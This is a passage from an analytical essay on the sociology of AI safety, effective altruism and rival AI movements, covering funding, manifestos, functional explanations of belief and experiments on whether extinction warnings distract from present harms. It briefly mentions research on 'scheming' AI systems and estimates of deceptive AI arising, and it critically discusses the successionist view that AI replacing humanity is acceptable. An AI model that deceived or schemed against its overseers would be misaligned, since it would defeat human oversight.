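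A *sociotechnical imaginary* is a shared vision of a desirable future that institutions support. It includes both a technology and the society that the technology is supposed to make possible. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, and Sang-Hyun Kim first used the term to compare nuclear power in two countries. American officials mainly promised to contain a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials promised national development. A reader who uses this concept will ask who is in charge in the future a text describes.

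### Ahmed and colleagues on AI safety

The best-known study of this kind is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton. First Monday published it in the same special issue as Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL. Ahmed says in a podcast interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), that the team started in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's money seemed about to strengthen a small, tightly knit community she had been noticing since graduate school.

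Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping groups of effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". They use "epistemic community" more loosely than Haas, to mean a community with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge, whether or not outsiders recognise its expertise. They draw their materials from four places where members recruit newcomers or produce knowledge, and argue that these activities reinforce one another.

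One sociological paper on these communities looks first at online forums and career advice. It opens with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI, joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the debates on forums and decides on a career in reducing the risks from AI. The student then takes a job building large language models at a technology company, and reads papers on making them safer only in spare time. By then the same community has shaped the student's reading, friendships and choice of career, so a change of mind about AI could mean giving up much more than it would have at the start.

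Sociologists also study forecasting in these communities. Members put dates and probabilities on the arrival of AGI and on catastrophe. These numbers are easier to repeat and act on than a worry, but they can also make a guess look like a measurement. People who are convinced by forecasts that AGI will arrive soon are the most likely to join the field, and some of them then help produce the next forecasts.

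The community's safety research works in a similar way. Ahmed and colleagues found that it relies heavily on trust and reputation, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field. Newcomers learn which problems matter from the papers that established members admire, and then write papers on those problems. The proposed code would require researchers to document their work well enough for outsiders to check it.

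Prize competitions bring in outsiders. In 2022, Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund announced a contest with prizes from $15,000 to $1.5 million. Beckstead described it in *Announcing the Future Fund’s AI Worldview Prize* as open to any work that would inform the fund's basic assumptions about AI. FTX went bankrupt before the fund could pay the prizes. Ahmed told Hendrix that the fund also paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and that some of them saw this as an ordinary grant and didn't ask what ideological project the money served.

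The amounts were large for a small field. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events up to June 2026, lists $18.7 million in named grants from the Future Fund to AI safety between February and August 2022, and estimates the total at about $32 million. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had been the main donor before then, and its spending on technical safety had peaked at $81.7 million in 2021.

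Ahmed and colleagues make a good case that one network connects these four sites. Their study is less clear about how much the network changes what people believe. To find out, a researcher would have to follow newcomers over several years or compare them with similar students who never joined. *Epistemic Norms* rightly describes monoculture only as a *risk*.

The prizes are some evidence against a monoculture. According to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the successor to the FTX competition paid $225,000 to six winners in 2023. They included economists who argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within decades, and an author who put the chance of deceptive AI arising by default below 1 per cent. The field's largest donor therefore rewarded some arguments that it was too worried. But the contest was about timelines and probabilities, so someone who thought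 these were the wrong questions had little chance of winning.

### The field since 2024

While planning the study, Ahmed and her co-authors wondered why it would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023. The community has since grown a great deal. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest for grant seekers, puts Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety at about $400 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026. Its figures for all listed funders add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of these numbers are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. If they are roughly right, Coefficient's share is falling, from about 72 to 56 per cent, but is still more than half.

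Other counts differ widely. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says only that Coefficient, Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That is doubtful, because the dataset contains only grants that its compiler could itemise. These total about $335 million for the two and a half years from 2024, less than the *Bulletin*'s estimate for Coefficient in 2025 alone.

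The dataset's list of organisations is better evidence of change. It includes 24 founded in 2024, more than in any other year, many of them tiny groups specialising in one technical problem. By one rough count, about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, compared with 400 in 2022. That is still few enough for people to know each other. Olson (2026) suggests in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

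Transformer describes a field in which researchers, funders and company employees in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices, friends and lovers. Much of the research appears on the AI Alignment Forum, which people can join only after winning the trust of existing members. Working on alignment professionally is not enough. The computer scientist David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine learning venues. One common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

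Some of this has innocent reasons. Peer review takes months, and reviewers in computer science are so overworked that some have passed the job to chatbots. But a field that skips peer review needs another way to catch its mistakes. Transformer cites researchers who compare work on "scheming" AI systems with the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago, in which hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. To help fix the problem, the founders of *An Alignment Journal* plan to pay reviewers and publish a reviewer's guide to each accepted paper, including its caveats.

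### How effective altruists decide what to fund

The most detailed evidence about how effective altruists reach their decisions comes from interviews. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) combines three originally separate studies, on neglected tropical diseases, on meat grown from animal cells, and on transhumanism and existential risk. Those studies included 177 interviews with scientists, officials, funders and activists, and the researchers conducted 40 more for the joint paper.

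The researchers use the term "philanthropic metric work" for making tools that compare and rank good causes. Effective altruists usually rank a cause by its importance, its tractability and how neglected it is. The researchers show how much a ranking can depend on the way such words are defined. Campaigners coined the label "neglected tropical diseases" in the early 2000s to distinguish illnesses such as leprosy from HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, which attracted most of the money. Max Dalton, later the director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, put both groups into one calculation because he thought the second group was underfunded too. He may have been right, but his definition of neglect changed the ranking before he calculated anything.

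With AI, there was much less to measure. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, at first declined to recommend a grant to MIRI. He knew little about AI, so he looked to people who should know more, and few of them endorsed MIRI's mission. In 2015, Open Philanthropy reversed its position after what it called a "shallow investigation". Karnofsky now thought that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody he knew of had thought harder about the problem than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

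AI researchers' lack of support for MIRI counted against it much less once Karnofsky decided that they weren't experts on the risks of superintelligence. This could be a reasonable correction, since few of them had studied those risks. But the investigation consisted of informal conversations with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm in public, so they were bound to say there was cause for worry.

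Taillandier and colleagues found plenty of doubt inside the movement. One donor called expected values for the far future "magic numbers", and another interviewee said that people had grown tired of the rigour of controlled trials. The researchers see a conflict between two ideals of philanthropy. In one, donors make risky bets on technology that could transform society, and in the other, experts make steady progress by directing money to whatever works best.

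The interviews are good evidence of disagreement and of how people justify their choices. They can't show how common each opinion is, because the researchers chose many interviewees for their knowledge and found others through introductions. The interviews also don't show that Open Philanthropy was wrong about AI, since a donor can reach a correct decision by a poor method.

### Three manifestos compared

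In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) use Jasanoff's concept to compare three opposing camps through one text from each: *The Problem* by MIRI, Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of Gebru's institute, DAIR. They examine what each text says about the future, the present social order, the role of science, and how much power people have to change course.

MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR give very different answers to the first three questions, as one would expect. MIRI warns of human extinction and wants governments to build an international "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen expects markets and machines to create abundance, and sees regulators as obstacles. DAIR wants researchers to pay the communities they work with and to be free to refuse to build something harmful.

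On the fourth question, Oldenburg and Papyshev reach the surprising conclusion that all three are determinists. MIRI thinks catastrophe is nearly certain unless governments act, Andreessen thinks markets are the only route to prosperity, and DAIR thinks AI will deepen inequality unless communities resist. All three treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy they propose. Oldenburg and Papyshev think this narrows the choices that governments consider, and they find similar assumptions in official policies from Brussels to Beijing.

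Asking all three camps, including the critics, the same questions is useful. But "determinism" is a strange name for the result. A doctor who says an infection will kill the patient without antibiotics is not a determinist, and she may be right. MIRI and DAIR both make conditional warnings like this to persuade people to act. The better criticism is that each text presents too few remedies, which readers can assess only by considering what else might work.

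The sample is also small. One text can't show how far accelerationists agree with Andreessen, and DAIR's text is largely about how to conduct research, so it was bound to cover the distant future less than MIRI's. Jasanoff's definition requires that institutions support a vision, and a manifesto alone can't show that they do. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they offer a snapshot and haven't traced how these ideas reach policymakers.

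### Measuring what technology's richest people believe

To learn what a whole group thinks, a researcher needs a sample that was not chosen for its opinions. In *A class for itself?*, Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021) started with Forbes's 2017 list of the 100 richest people in technology. They collected 49,790 tweets from the 30 who had verified Twitter accounts in English, and the same number from a random sample of American users. They also collected 60 mission statements from the group's charitable foundations and 17 letters in which its members promised to give away half their wealth.

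They then counted words by computer. About 9 per cent of the elite's tweets contained words related to merit, compared with under 5 per cent of other users' tweets. Words about achievement were also about twice as frequent in the elite's tweets. In their letters, the elite promised to make the world a better place, but so did other very rich donors, who used religious words twice as often. The researchers conclude that the technology elite has a distinctive outlook that is meritocratic, missionary and inconsistent about democracy.

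Anyone can repeat such a count, which is its main advantage over a critic's selection of quotations. But the count ignored context, and its list of merit words included "great", "value", "plus" and "edge". "Great" was one of the two words the elite used most, and an executive who tweets about a great quarter is not defending meritocracy. It would also have been more informative to compare the elite with executives in oil or banking than with ordinary users, since people who run companies presumably talk about achievement more than people chatting with friends do.

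Surveys can ask about beliefs directly. A 2017 survey covered technology founders, political donors and the public, and drew its founders from a database of companies that had raised venture capital, according to Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (2023). Nobody had to belong to a movement to be asked, which avoids the main weakness of the effective altruists' surveys of themselves. More than 600 founders took part. Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley’s long-term politics* reports that most founders supported the Democrats and higher taxes for redistribution, which contradicted the common view of them as libertarians. The survey predates ChatGPT and the founders' later quarrels with the Democrats, so it is a poor guide to their politics now.

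*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* codes 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, sentence by sentence. It scores each text by how far claims for technology's superiority outweigh criticism of that idea. The executives ranged from enthusiasts to sceptics, and their views diverged further after ChatGPT appeared. Published texts are evidence of what executives want people to hear, which may differ from what they believe.

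### What computer science will publish

Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf (2024), who edited the special issue that carried Ahmed's study, argue in *Introduction for the special issue* that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what anyone can say in mainstream computer science publications. They say that authors can't, for example, name this power there.

Their evidence comes partly from papers that other venues had turned down. Burrell told Hendrix that she knew of many papers about power in AI that had not found a venue, including one of her own. The editors asked contributors for the reviews they had received earlier, and Metcalf says that many reviewers had objected that the papers named power, were negative about the community or generalised about people. He considers these objections unfair because the papers rested on historical and sociological evidence.

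Such reviews show that some reviewers disliked this kind of criticism, but not that industry money was the reason, since some papers are "too generalising". To test whether industry funding influences reviewers, a researcher could send them two versions of a paper with the same evidence, only one of which names companies and funders, and compare the responses of reviewers who have industry funding with those of reviewers who don't.

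The evidence of censorship inside companies is stronger. Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, and the company said she had resigned. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that the prospect of refusal affected which projects people started. Another former OpenAI researcher said that the bar for claims about AI's benefits was much lower than for claims about its harms. These accounts come from a few people, but they support part of Burrell and Metcalf's argument and suggest that safety researchers face the same pressure as critics of corporate power.

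Burrell and Metcalf set up a "supportive" peer review for their special issue, in which the contributors reviewed one another's work. Authors who expect hostility elsewhere may well need this. But contributors to the same issue may share blind spots, and critics make a similar complaint about AI safety researchers who mostly discuss their work with one another.

### True beliefs have social causes too

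*Whose Safety?* argues against the field of AI safety, partly by describing it as an epistemic community with its own terminology and "overlapping funding networks". Ahmed and colleagues' account is not in itself a case against the field, because explaining how people come to hold a belief does not show that the belief is wrong. The sociologist David Bloor, who helped found the "strong programme" in the sociology of science at Edinburgh, made the classic argument for this point.

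In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), Bloor criticised scholars who explained bad science by social causes such as class, money or religion, but explained good science by saying that the scientists had seen the truth. Under his *symmetry principle*, the same types of cause should explain both true and false beliefs. For example, people who accept modern chemistry also learned it from teachers, in institutions that somebody paid for. Bloor added that sociologists must be able to explain their own beliefs in the same way.

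A map of the network of people who hold a belief does not show whether the belief is true. The scientists who warned about the ozone layer had similar training, read the same journals and depended on a few public funders. Early twentieth-century eugenicists also had their own journals and meetings, and wealthy foundations paid for their research. A map of either network would show a small, close-knit group with great influence over policy, although the ozone scientists were right and the eugenicists were disastrously wrong.

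The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that Bloor had gone too far. Careful experiments can be part of the reason scientists accept a claim, and many false beliefs have no such support. This is a good objection to treating every belief as if it had the same causes. But it doesn't help a critic who has found only shared funding and training, because those are present whether or not the experiments are sound.

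Social pressure can also discourage people from taking a belief seriously. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that he would lose his funding if he worked on AI safety, which was then a fringe subject. If grants make believers' agreement weaker evidence for their beliefs, the threat of losing grants also made other researchers' indifference weaker evidence against them. Sociologists can help readers judge whether a belief is true by finding out how a community treats contrary evidence, for instance whether people who publish it lose their jobs or win prizes. The claim that beliefs about AI persist *because* they benefit funders would need separate evidence.

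### The same methods applied to AI ethics

Ahmed and colleagues say they don't examine the AI ethics community in depth. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied both the safety and ethics communities. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped who had written papers with whom.

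Both groups kept largely to themselves. Safety researchers had 73.5 per cent of their collaborations with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2 per cent of theirs with other ethics researchers. By this measure, AI ethics is only slightly less insular than AI safety, which AI ethics researchers criticise for its insularity. Five per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two groups.

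But people naturally write papers with others who study the same subject, and one would want the figures for, say, computer vision and robotics before calling either group unusually closed. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with randomly rearranged versions of it, which rules out chance but not this explanation. Their "schism" also leaves many researchers in between, since 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers belonged to neither camp because their work used the vocabulary of both.

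A study of AI ethics modelled on Ahmed's would find many of the same mechanisms. The field has its own conferences and terms, such as "sociotechnical" and "harms". Students find a subject, a supervisor and friends there. DAIR began in 2021 with money from the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations, which have political commitments just as Coefficient Giving does. Accelerationists would be even easier to map, because many of them depend on venture capital firms and talk to one another on X and podcasts.

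Forecasting is the one site without a close counterpart in AI ethics. Ahmed and colleagues treat it as a way of reinforcing shared beliefs, and it can be, but publishing a date and a probability also makes it easy for outsiders to see when a forecast was wrong.

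## Whose interests the beliefs serve

Critics often argue that beliefs about AI spread because powerful people gain from them. Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It*, asks why companies that warn of human extinction don't shut down their AI systems. She concludes that the warnings conceal the technology industry's reactionary aims. This is a functional criticism, because it concerns what the warnings do for the people who give them. Critics make four main claims of this kind, and the evidence for them varies widely.

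### Four claims about who benefits

Some critics claim that warnings of extinction advertise AI and distract people from the harm it does now. A machine that could end the world must be very powerful, so a warning can make a company look like a good investment. People who worry about extinction may also pay less attention to biased software or to the electricity that data centres use. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that extinction is a convenient risk for companies to discuss, because either AI stays under control and the profits continue, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. This reasoning fits an executive who talks vaguely about danger, but it fits MIRI badly, since MIRI's draft treaty would restrict the training of the models that companies hope to sell.

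*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes "deep hype" as a long-lasting pattern of exaggerated promises about the transformation of civilisation, which nobody can check now because they concern an undefined future. Ordinary hype tends to collapse when a product disappoints, but deep hype can attract money for much longer because the date and even the meaning of AGI remain open. Deep hype also draws on fear. Belsunces Gonçalves describes existential risks as "wishful worries", a term for imagined threats that overshadow present problems, and thinks they let technology leaders pose as guardians of humanity's future.

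The paper is a theoretical reading of statements by people who promote AGI, so it shows what they said but not how investors responded. Some of those statements also fit the theory badly. Shane Legg of DeepMind gave even odds in 2011 that AGI would arrive by 2028, and his co-founder Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that it would begin to happen in 2030. Anyone will soon be able to check these forecasts, which were made fourteen years apart but give dates only two years apart. Belsunces Gonçalves compares AGI to nuclear fusion, which always seems just beyond reach, but AI has advanced too quickly since then for the comparison to be convincing.

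The New Republic says that effective altruism, especially in its longtermist form, gives the very rich something close to a "moral permission structure" that celebrates wealth and excuses luxury. Someone who could save millions of future lives with a fortune has a reason to make one, and can treat the harm done along the way as minor. The magazine concedes that this is not true of everyone in the movement, and that effective altruists with some humility about what they know often fund worthy projects.

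Its main example is Bankman-Fried, who, by its account, admitted to a journalist after FTX collapsed that his altruism had hidden a scramble for wealth and power. But professing a belief can deceive other people even if the speaker doesn't hold it, whereas a belief works as a licence by easing the conscience of someone who does. If Bankman-Fried's altruism was only a deception, his case is weak evidence of what longtermism does to sincere believers. Other beliefs have also given the rich a licence. In 1889, Andrew Carnegie defended great fortunes on the ground that their owners could spend them for the public good.

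Critics also say that accelerationism serves investors. Venture capital firms back companies that have no profits yet, so they need other people to believe in large future returns. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that Andreessen turns AI development into a moral obligation by calling preventable deaths from slower AI a form of murder. Andreessen wrote the manifesto himself, and his firm plainly benefits. But most people with "e/acc" in their usernames own no share of his funds, so his interests don't explain why they agree with him.

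Finally, critics say that talk of inevitability discourages regulation. In 2025, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded a company to automate work, wrote that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. Loi and colleagues fear that people who take superintelligence for granted will stop asking what kinds of AI they want, and ask only how to align the kind that is coming. This is plausible, since a legislator who thinks nobody can stop a technology has little reason to try. But the belief could also prompt legislators to prepare for the technology's effects.

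### From a benefit to an explanation

The claim that people hold a belief because it benefits investors is about the belief's causes, and it needs much more evidence than the claim that the belief has this effect. Fire insurers benefit from the belief that houses burn down, but people believed it before there were any insurers, because they had seen houses burn down. Buchanan and Levinson attribute the claim about causes to functionalists, who hold that ideologies exist *because* they support unjust social orders.

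The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, who tried to rescue what was sound in Marx, thought most explanations of this kind were incomplete. In *One Hundred Years of Marxist Social Science*, published in the London Review of Books, he accepts that a benefit can explain a practice if the benefit keeps the practice going through some mechanism. He complains that social scientists too often find that a practice benefits somebody and assume that this explains it.

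This feedback could spread a belief about AI. Some engineers think that AI may kill everyone, and others think this is absurd. A company might notice that the worried engineers impress investors, and so hire more of them and pay for their conferences. After some years, worry would be common in the industry partly because it benefits the company, even if every worried engineer is sincere. If the company had hired without regard to these opinions, the worry might still have benefited it, but the benefit would not explain why anyone was worried.

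Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence in the 2000s, when no company had such a product to advertise, so advertising can't explain where the idea came from. But it might help explain why executives repeated the idea twenty years later.

Elster's other objection is that anyone can invent a function. He writes that radical theorists such as Michel Foucault and Pierre Bourdieu argue with "frictionless ingenuity" that societies are organised for oppression, even when nobody can identify an oppressor. Elsewhere he mocks Marxists for saying that when the state acts against capitalists' short-term interests, it is protecting their long-term ones.

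Belsunces Gonçalves's theory is open to the same objection. He thinks technology leaders keep their power by shaping or eroding regulation, and sustain the hype by both promising abundance and predicting disaster. Altman has said both that AGI will bring enormous changes and that the world will mostly go on in the same way. Belsunces Gonçalves uses both statements as evidence against him, so it is hard to think of anything Altman could have said that would have counted against the theory.

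The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended functional explanation against Elster, arguing that people can have good evidence for a function before they know the mechanism. Before Darwin, naturalists could reasonably believe that birds had hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, but only if they saw a regular pattern of features appearing where they would be useful.

Warnings of extinction don't clearly follow such a pattern. If such warnings helped sell AI, every company selling AI would have a reason to give them. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have given them, but Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, has criticised them, and Yann LeCun ridiculed them while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. A critic could reply that different messages suit different companies. That may be true, but the critic would have to say in advance which message suits which company.

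### Explanations that need no ideology

Marx and his followers used the concept of ideology to explain why people help to maintain institutions that harm them. *Ideology, Irrationality and Collectively Self‐defeating Behavior* (Heath, 2000) argues that this explanation is often unnecessary. People who understand their situation can still act against their common interest, because none of them can change the outcome alone.

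The race to build AGI may be an example. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. Each would most like to race while the other slows down. Its second choice is for both to slow down, its third is for both to race, and its last is to slow down alone. Each pair of numbers in the table gives A's ranking of the outcome, then B's, with 1 as the best.

| | B slows down | B races |
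|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| A races | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing. If B slows down, A gets its first choice instead of its second, and if B races, A gets its third choice instead of its last. B can reason in the same way, so both race, although both would have preferred to slow down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company has misunderstood anything, and persuading the managers that accelerationism is an ideology would not change what they do. An engineer who fears AI but keeps building it may reason similarly that resigning would only give the job to someone else.

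In *Ideology Critique and Game Theory*, Barrett (2023) accepts that collective action problems explain many bad arrangements, but he thinks Heath goes too far in saying they explain the vast majority of oppressive practices. He also shows that beliefs can determine which game people are playing. Suppose the managers come to see racing alone as so dangerous that they would rather both companies slowed down. Ranks 1 and 2 then swap for each company, and slowing down together becomes stable as long as each trusts the other to do it.

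A critic can also show people an option they had overlooked. In Barrett's example, two prisoners who think they can only confess or keep silent discover they can call a lawyer. In the AI race, that option might be a treaty with inspections, under which neither company could gain by racing alone. People who hear that the race is inevitable could easily miss this option, so Heath's objection does fairly little to weaken the complaint about such talk.

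Self-interest also leaves some behaviour unexplained. *The Explanatory Power of Ideology* replies to Heath that ideology explains a great deal if the term covers movements that challenge the existing order as well as beliefs that support it. A prisoner's dilemma can explain why a company keeps racing, but not why an effective altruist gives away half a salary or why donors supported MIRI when almost nobody else took it seriously. *Ideology vs. Collective Action* recommends choosing between the two kinds of explanation case by case.

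### What would fill the gap

To explain a belief by its benefits, a critic needs a mechanism that selects beliefs for those benefits and a prediction that could turn out to be false. Funding, hiring and media attention are the most likely mechanisms. The table gives a possible test for each of the four claims.

| Claim | Possible mechanism | Prediction that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of extinction sell AI | Investors prefer companies whose leaders give such warnings | These companies raise more money than similar companies whose leaders don't |
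| Longtermism licenses great wealth | Rich donors fund philosophers who approve of it | Donors withdraw when the people they fund call for taxes on wealth |
| Accelerationism serves investors | Investment firms hire and publicise accelerationists | Investors in AI hold the view more often than equally rich people in other industries |
| Inevitability disarms regulators | Journalists and officials pay most attention to confident forecasts | Legislators who hear that AGI is inevitable become less willing to regulate it |

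Loi and colleagues come closest to describing a mechanism. They report that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that in 2022 its Technology Policy Fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's year-long forums on AI. The placement shows that effective altruists had access to an important office, but not that they changed Heinrich's views or got him his role in the forums. He had already co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019.

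The money came from a foundation, not the AI companies, so a critic who thinks it serves the companies has to explain why the foundation would select beliefs for the companies' benefit. Loi and colleagues say that effective altruism and longtermism fit well with the politics of the current American administration, but the administration has since attacked effective altruists by name.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

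Researchers have tested the distraction claim more directly than the others. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made this claim when it urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the claim is right, people who hear more about extinction should become less concerned about present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they couldn't choose them afterwards to fit the results. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

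Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read only about catastrophic risks, another only about immediate harms, and a third only about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

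The headlines about extinction had the effect one would expect on beliefs about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment the rise was 0.31, but the evidence for it was weak. The distraction claim depends on what the same headlines did to ratings of *immediate* harms:

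| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
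| Their impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting an effect at least this large by chance if the headlines did nothing. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the values upwards because they tested so many hypotheses that some would have looked true by luck. By the usual standard of 0.05, only the rise in the first row is convincing, and it goes against the distraction claim.

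The only result that supports the claim is the 0.42-point drop in the second experiment. It narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, so it would be wrong to ignore it. But the larger third experiment found a slight rise. Its participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read.

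These experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make ordinary people indifferent to bias or job losses. They can't show what years of such headlines do. More importantly, survey respondents can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a legislature with ten days for hearings has to choose between them. None of the experiments studied the agendas of legislators, editors or foundations. Belsunces Gonçalves and Loi and colleagues say that talk of extinction redirects resources as well as attention, and the experiments didn't test whether it redirects resources.

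A researcher could test whether prominent warnings about AI distract politicians from its present harms by counting hearings, bills and grants before and after the warnings. The result might depend on whether the researcher looks at the number devoted to present harms or their share of the total. Suppose a parliament held five hearings on AI in one year, four of them about present harms, and twenty the next year, eight of them about present harms. The share about present harms fell from 80 to 40 per cent, but the number doubled. A critic would see the lower share as distraction, while an AI safety advocate would conclude that the warnings had made politicians take all of AI more seriously. To decide between them, one would have to know how many hearings there would have been without the warnings.

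### Beliefs that comfort the believer

Anyone who claims that a belief spreads because it benefits the powerful has to explain why everyone else accepts it. Critical theorists often answer that the ruling class controls schools, churches and news agencies. The philosopher Brian Kogelmann considers this answer seriously flawed and explores the alternative that people accept the ruling class's ideology because they themselves benefit from believing it.

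In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit offers a similar explanation of the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Kulveit calls the discomfort of holding such conflicting beliefs cognitive dissonance. Other sources he gives for it include sadness that machines may make human achievements irrelevant, and the clash between fear of AI and a long experience of technology improving life.

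People then recombine old ideas, and the combinations that relieve the tension spread. Successionism relieves it by letting adherents see themselves as heroes on the right side of history and believe that the future will be good. The old ideas it combines include contempt for humans as "dumb apes", the claim that preferring humans is a prejudice like racism, and Moravec's picture of machines as humanity's children. Nobody has to design the ideology or profit from it, because it spreads by comforting the people who believe it.

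Kulveit therefore proposes a mechanism, which many functional critics do not. He also makes a testable prediction that the tension will be strongest among people close to AGI development and will grow as AGI approaches. Surveys could show whether successionism is more common inside AI companies than among similar engineers elsewhere.

Dissonance may explain why a worried engineer wants some comforting belief, but it doesn't explain why anyone adopts successionism in particular. As Kulveit says himself, builders can relieve the same tension by telling themselves that the good guys should develop AGI first, or that they have to be close to the technology to make it safe. Many AI safety researchers believe that, and successionism is much rarer than these alternatives. Memetic explanations also tend to leave out people's own reasons, which conflicts with the doctrine that social scientists must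 explain social phenomena by individuals' actions and the motives behind them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, that doctrine rules out or downgrades memetics.

Kulveit begins by setting aside whether successionism is true. He later calls it "both false and dangerous", and in an appendix he gives arguments against it, such as that most people want their children to inherit the future and that replacing humanity would be irreversible. These arguments have to succeed without the psychological explanation of why people believe in successionism, because a comforting belief can still be true.

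Commenters on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* raised this objection. One pointed out that people could tell the same kind of story about the fear of AI, and cited the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that part of the fear's appeal is feeling that one has a secret, momentous insight. Another complained that talk of memes lends authority to the old charge that opponents believe what suits them, without testing it.

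Kulveit replied that successionism needs a special explanation because it doesn't help people predict events or solve practical problems, and because almost no philosophers endorse it. These are reasonable grounds for looking for other causes of the belief, but they depend on his judgement that the arguments for successionism are bad. He agreed that the spread of fear about AI was "also somewhat strange" and said he had notes for an essay on it.

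### What the critics gain

Critics of AI movements have interests too. AlgorithmWatch develops assessments of AI's effects on people's rights and investigates the harm that existing systems do. Loi and colleagues conclude that the public should focus on these problems, which benefits AlgorithmWatch as much as talk of superintelligence benefits an AI company. Belsunces Gonçalves wants to contribute to the new field of "hype studies", which held its first conference at his university in September 2025. Academics can build their reputations by coining a term such as "deep hype", and magazines attract readers with stories about sinister billionaires. Kulveit's essay helps his side in its dispute with accelerationists.

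Much less money is at stake for AlgorithmWatch than for an AI company, so the temptation is probably smaller. But foundations that care about present harms may well select researchers who say that extinction is a distraction. To show this, one would have to compare the grants of AI ethics researchers who make this claim with those of equally accomplished colleagues who don't. Nobody seems to have made a comparison like this for either side.

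Some people have also made sacrifices for their beliefs. Gebru left Google after the dispute over her paper on large language models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who feared that OpenAI would handle AGI recklessly, left the company in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep his shares. Both gained a reputation and a large audience, which a functional critic could cite as evidence of self-interest, but neither could have counted on this at the time. Critics who treat gains and losses alike as signs of self-interest also can't distinguish a sincere belief from a convenient one.

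## Criteria for calling an ideology dangerous

Whether a belief benefits powerful people is a separate question from whether it is dangerous, so showing that an ideology is dangerous requires its own evidence. The word "dangerous" also needs care, because people use it in at least three senses.

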